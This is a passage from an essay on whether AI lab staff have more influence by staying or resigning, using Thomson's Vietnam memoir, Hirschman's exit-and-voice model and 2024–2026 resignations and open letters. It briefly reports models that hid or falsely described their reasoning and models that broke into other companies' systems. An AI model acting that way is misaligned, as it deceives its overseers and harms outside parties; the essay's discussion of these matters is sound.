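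Senior officials also used the doubters to calm the war's critics, because they seemed best able to do it. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

Thomson was writing about his own circle from memory, and he can't show what would have happened if more of them had resigned. He grants that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left sooner. Some people who knew Johnson think he made up his own mind about the war, largely to protect his domestic programme. If they are right, the doubters' silence did less harm than Thomson feared, but the influence the doubters hoped to keep by staying silent was also less useful.

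### When an employer has reason to listen

The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to change it from inside "voice". In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), he argued that voice works better when the people in charge believe the speaker might leave. He discussed Thomson's article and thought that official dissenters like Ball had given up their strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest, in exchange for being heard.

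Hirschman did not think every unhappy member should leave an organisation, because the people who mind most about its decline are often the first to go, leaving few who will complain. He also noticed that as a dangerous organisation gets worse, its members find it harder to leave because they become more convinced that they must stay to prevent the worst outcome. AI researchers who expect a catastrophe are in this position, and they would also have to live with whatever the lab built after they left.

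Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned Hirschman's framework into a formal model. A simple game of the same kind shows how it applies to a company. Suppose an engineer objects to a practice that is worth *G* to her employer. Let *L* be what the employer would lose if she left. Let *E* be how much better off she would be if she left than if she stayed and the practice continued, which may be a negative number. If the employer ignores her, she will leave only if *E* is above zero. The employer therefore gives way only if

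*E* > 0 and *L* > *G*

If a practice is worth $20 million to an employer and losing an engineer who objects to it would cost $5 million, the employer will ignore her objection even if it knows she will leave. If five such engineers would leave together, the employer would lose $25 million, so it would drop the practice. But it can ignore all five if they would stay whatever happened.

The game leaves out persuasion. An engineer may convince her managers without a threat, especially if what she wants also helps the company. The game also assumes that the employer knows whether she would leave, though often neither side is sure.

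### Four people who left

Jan Leike argued for different priorities at OpenAI from a senior position and did not get what he wanted. He co-led the company's Superalignment team, which did not get the computing power it had been promised. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

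OpenAI set up a safety committee of its board less than two weeks after Leike's public criticism. Altman sat on it at first, but left when it became a more independent committee under Zico Kolter, which later delayed some models. Leike's departure probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Sutskever had left in the same week, journalists were criticising OpenAI's contracts, and the company had just begun training a new model.

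Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had an experience much like Ball's. He told The New York Times that in 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman agreed but little changed. He left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He also refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

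After Vox reported on these contracts in May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares. Of the changes that followed these four departures, this one is the easiest to trace to the person who left, though leaked documents and embarrassing headlines were much of the reason for it. It let former employees speak more freely but did not directly change how OpenAI built its models.

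Mrinank Sharma achieved more from inside Anthropic, where he led a research team on safeguards. He was the first author of the company's early 2025 paper on the classifiers it later used against biological weapons. In his February 2026 resignation letter, he said he was proud of getting such defences into use. Anthropic's safety framework called for such safeguards, so Sharma was helping the company do something it already wanted to do.

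Sharma also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. He gave no example. Two weeks later Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, but he had not mentioned the pledge, and outsiders can't tell whether he was thinking of it. Anthropic announced no change in response to his letter, and it would have been hard to do so because he had not asked for anything specific.

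Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026 drew far more attention. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Anthropic's reputation for safety helped attract him. But Coxon wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. His case does not fit easily with Amodei's account of recruitment, in which such researchers reward a lab for its good practices.

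His criticism of Anthropic was mostly about the future. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would cut corners. He also thought its staff sometimes feared OpenAI and China too much, which helped them justify going faster. He had been there for only four months, and in his public statements he did not describe any proposal that Anthropic had rejected. His case is therefore better evidence about what publicity can do than about whether Anthropic listens to its employees.

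After heavy publicity, some AI workers urged their executives to pause development, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Irish Times, 2026), which carries a New York Times report. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, who had managed an Anthropic safety team, called for more transparency and independent safeguards.

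Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His resignation may have affected the timing, but Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow AI development, and the attack on Hugging Face had since made the danger much more vivid. Coxon did not think his departure alone would slow the race.

### Why others stay

Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic is "trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees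 tended to be more worried. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks said the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Researchers can apply the company's argument to themselves, saying that if those who worry about catastrophe leave, the lab will carry on with people who worry less. The strength of this argument depends on the job. A pretraining researcher makes models more capable, so his departure slows the lab slightly if nobody equally good replaces him. If a researcher who looks for deception in models leaves and a less able one takes over, the lab may move just as fast but detect less deception.

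Coxon answered this in his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries in Turkish. He argued that anyone who joins the race to hurry alignment research needs extraordinary confidence that no better path is available. He was more hopeful about agreements between labs, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made more feasible. He asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because it is all happening anyway, which is the replacement excuse, or use the moment to demand different conditions. Researchers can make such demands without resigning. When Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group meant to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, she similarly encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

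There is some evidence that people at the labs fell into the effectiveness trap. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation, told The New York Times that people had long kept quiet because they feared seeming too alarmist, much as Thomson's colleagues feared losing their effectiveness. Both men want more people to speak out, so they may exaggerate the silence. By September 2026, more people were speaking out.

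The Anthropic employees who had assured critics that the pause pledge was firm also resemble Thomson's doubting colleagues, whom Johnson's officials sent to meet Quakers and clergymen. A worried researcher defends a lab more convincingly than its press office does. But the government ordered Thomson's colleagues to meet critics, while the Anthropic employees seem to have believed what they said.

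Anthropic lets Hubinger, its alignment lead, say that the company has no plan, which makes it much more open than Johnson's White House was. But Ball's colleagues also heard him out, so Hubinger's frankness doesn't by itself show that he has influence. A decision that Anthropic changed because Hubinger objected would be stronger evidence, and nobody has publicly identified one.

### The cost of leaving and the cost of speaking

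AI labs pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property in stages. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after a year, she gives up $3 million, or $9 million if the share price has tripled. Leaving therefore becomes more expensive as the company succeeds, and it may be succeeding because of the powerful models that worry her. In the game above, unvested shares reduce *E*. A large enough grant makes *E* negative, and an employer who knows this has little reason to fear her resignation.

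Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which could lose value if investors took his warning seriously. This is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't make his forecast any more accurate.

A non-disparagement clause, in which an employee promises not to criticise the company, makes it riskier to speak out after leaving. OpenAI's version was unusually harsh because it put shares that people had already earned at risk. It also forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because she was content or because she stood to lose a lot of money.

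Anthropic had also used such clauses in some severance agreements. After people on LessWrong raised the issue in 2024, the company said it would stop using them routinely and that people who had already signed them were free to raise safety concerns. It added a similar protection to its RSP that October.

California's SB 53 bars retaliation against certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to offer them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law does not help employees who lose unvested shares by resigning, and it would not cover most engineers. People can also keep quiet when no contract requires it. Public Books' *Listen Closely* gives the example of James Mattis, who resigned as defence secretary in 2018 after deep disagreements with President Trump and then refrained from criticising him in public until June 2020.

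### What employees can do together

The clearest demonstration of Hirschman's point at an AI lab came when employees threatened to leave in opposition to a board that wanted more control over the chief executive. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs. OpenAI would have been worth little without its employees, and the board gave way within days. Money usually discourages employees from threatening to leave, but here it encouraged them, because a sale that would have let them cash in some of their shares depended on the company surviving.

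Employees have also used this power to push for caution. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from military drones, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire. Eight years later it signed the classified agreement with the Pentagon despite protests from hundreds of staff.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of the leading labs warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to control it, and that each company was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures at first and more than 1,300 by September. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired it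 partly because it asked only for preparation, so people who disagreed about whether to slow down immediately could all sign.

The signatories did not threaten to leave, and they addressed the government rather than their employers. The letter is also hard to describe as pressure on executives, because some of them signed it or helped to write it. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

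The letter's effect on what the companies said was modest:

| Company | Before the letter | In response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Said in June that an option to slow or pause would be good | Supported the letter and pointed to its own earlier research |
| OpenAI | Altman had called for an international watchdog | Said the world would need to pace progress "at some point in the future" |
| Google | Hassabis had also called for an international watchdog | Said it was committed to developing AI safely |

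The responses come from CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* and Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training, partly in response to growing concern among staff. But both were also investigating models that had broken into other companies' systems, which gave them a more urgent reason to pause.

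The letter may have had more effect on the employees themselves. John Schulman, an OpenAI founder who now works at Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed it because it helped establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. Five engineers who would each quit if the other four did can't credibly threaten to leave until they know about one another. More than a thousand people now know that many colleagues and competitors share their concern, though signing a letter is much easier than giving up a job.

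In November the warnings became more alarming and less public. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers had seen models hide their reasoning or give a false account of it. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

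Anonymity protected these sources' jobs and shares, but it made their claims harder to check and kept their employers from knowing how many might leave. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

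Six days after the report, Amodei announced the delay in training Anthropic's next model. The report can't have caused it, since Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay. The same employees may have argued privately for a delay before then, but neither they nor the company has said so.

### Advice for people considering such a job

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has long held that work at leading AI companies could be both very valuable and very harmful. In a guide first published in 2023 and since revised, it advises people to judge the role as well as the company. It is more favourable to jobs in safety and security than to jobs that mainly make models more capable. Elsewhere it warns that it is nearly always a mistake to take a job that does serious direct harm, even if the overall benefits seem larger. The two pieces of advice are consistent only if a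 safety job at a lab does not itself do serious harm.

Some critics doubt that safety work can be separated from the rest of the lab's work. In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. He cited OpenAI's contracts and its treatment of the Superalignment team, and worried that newcomers would not understand what they were joining. 80,000 Hours replied that it listed particular jobs it thought useful and was not endorsing the company. Arnold's objection is strongest for people at the start of their careers, who have little influence inside a lab and too few other job offers to make a threat to leave believable. Critics who oppose all safety work at labs add that a respected safety team makes a lab look more responsible than it is, as Shapira said of Anthropic.

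Neither side can settle the question in general, because the answer depends so much on what the person does once hired. But someone who takes such a job can decide beforehand what would count as failure.

### An engineer's written plan

Suppose an engineer called Nadia joins a lab to test its models for dangerous abilities. In January she writes down three changes she hopes to bring about within a year: the lab will give her team at least four weeks to test each major model, publish the results, including embarrassing ones, and let an outside group repeat the tests.

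She also writes down that she will leave if the lab releases a model that crosses the lab's own danger threshold without the safeguards it promised, or if none of her three changes has happened by the following January. She tells her manager about the changes she wants. She gives a dated copy of the whole plan, without any confidential information, to a friend who owns no shares in an AI company and has agreed to question her about it in a year. She also saves enough to live on for several months, so that she can afford to leave.

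Nadia then estimates how likely she is to have any influence, and starts at 60%. If she does have influence, she gives each change a 60% chance. If she doesn't, she gives each a 20% chance anyway, because a law or a rival's example might bring it about. If the three changes are independent, Bayes' rule gives the following results at the end of the year:

| Changes that happened | Chance that she has influence |
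|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| One | 53% |
| Two | 87% |
| Three | 98% |

If one of the three changes happens, she should be slightly less confident than she was at the start. Without the written estimate, she would probably treat that one change as proof that she was right to stay.

Suppose that by the next January the lab gives her team two weeks for testing, up from one, but publishes nothing and admits no outsiders. By her own definition, none of the changes has happened. She is tempted to rationalise that two weeks is real progress and that next year's model will be the one that matters, which is how the effectiveness trap works. Her friend can point out that she had asked for four weeks, and that she could make the same argument about next year's model again in a year.

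A different reason for staying might be sound. Suppose that in November the lab signed an agreement with an outside group, to begin in March, and put Nadia in charge of it, and that she told her friend then instead of waiting for the review. The agreement is new information about one of the changes on her list, and it would stop being a reason to stay if the group had not arrived by April. She could reasonably give the lab until then, provided she writes the new date down. But if the lab had released a model in breach of its own promises, her other condition for leaving would still be met, despite the agreement.

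She should also record how many of her shares are about to vest. If she wants to stay until April and shares worth $1 million vest in March, her friend should ask whether she would still want to stay if they had vested in December.

The plan can go wrong if Nadia chooses goals so easy that she can hardly fail, or leaves just before a slow effort succeeds. Showing the goals to her friend at the start helps with the first problem but not much with the second. She still has an advantage over Karnofsky, who privately wrote down some circumstances in which he thinks Anthropic should pause alone. If he changes his mind about them, nobody outside can ask him why.

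### The four questions

Kokotajlo and Coxon risked or gave up a lot of money. Leike gave up a senior post but soon had another at a competitor. Those who stayed kept very well-paid jobs, which gives them a reason to overestimate their influence, though it doesn't make them wrong. Most people risked little by signing the July letter, especially once their own chief executive or chief scientist had signed.

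OpenAI changed its contracts after Kokotajlo's refusal, and Anthropic deployed the kind of defences Sharma had worked on. Leike's departure may have helped create a safety committee with real power. Nobody has shown that a lab abandoned a model or stopped a training run because of one employee, whether that employee stayed or left.

The Hugging Face attack explains much of what the companies said and did in the second half of 2026. It alarmed employees and executives at the same time, so it is hard to tell which group influenced the other.

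Thomson thought that people who take part in a decision acquire a stake in it, and that the stake grows with every decision that follows. An employee's standards can therefore shift without pressure from management. Thomson noticed this in himself. In 1965 and 1966, as the bombing continued, he and others who stayed kept telling one another that peace talks would begin within six months.
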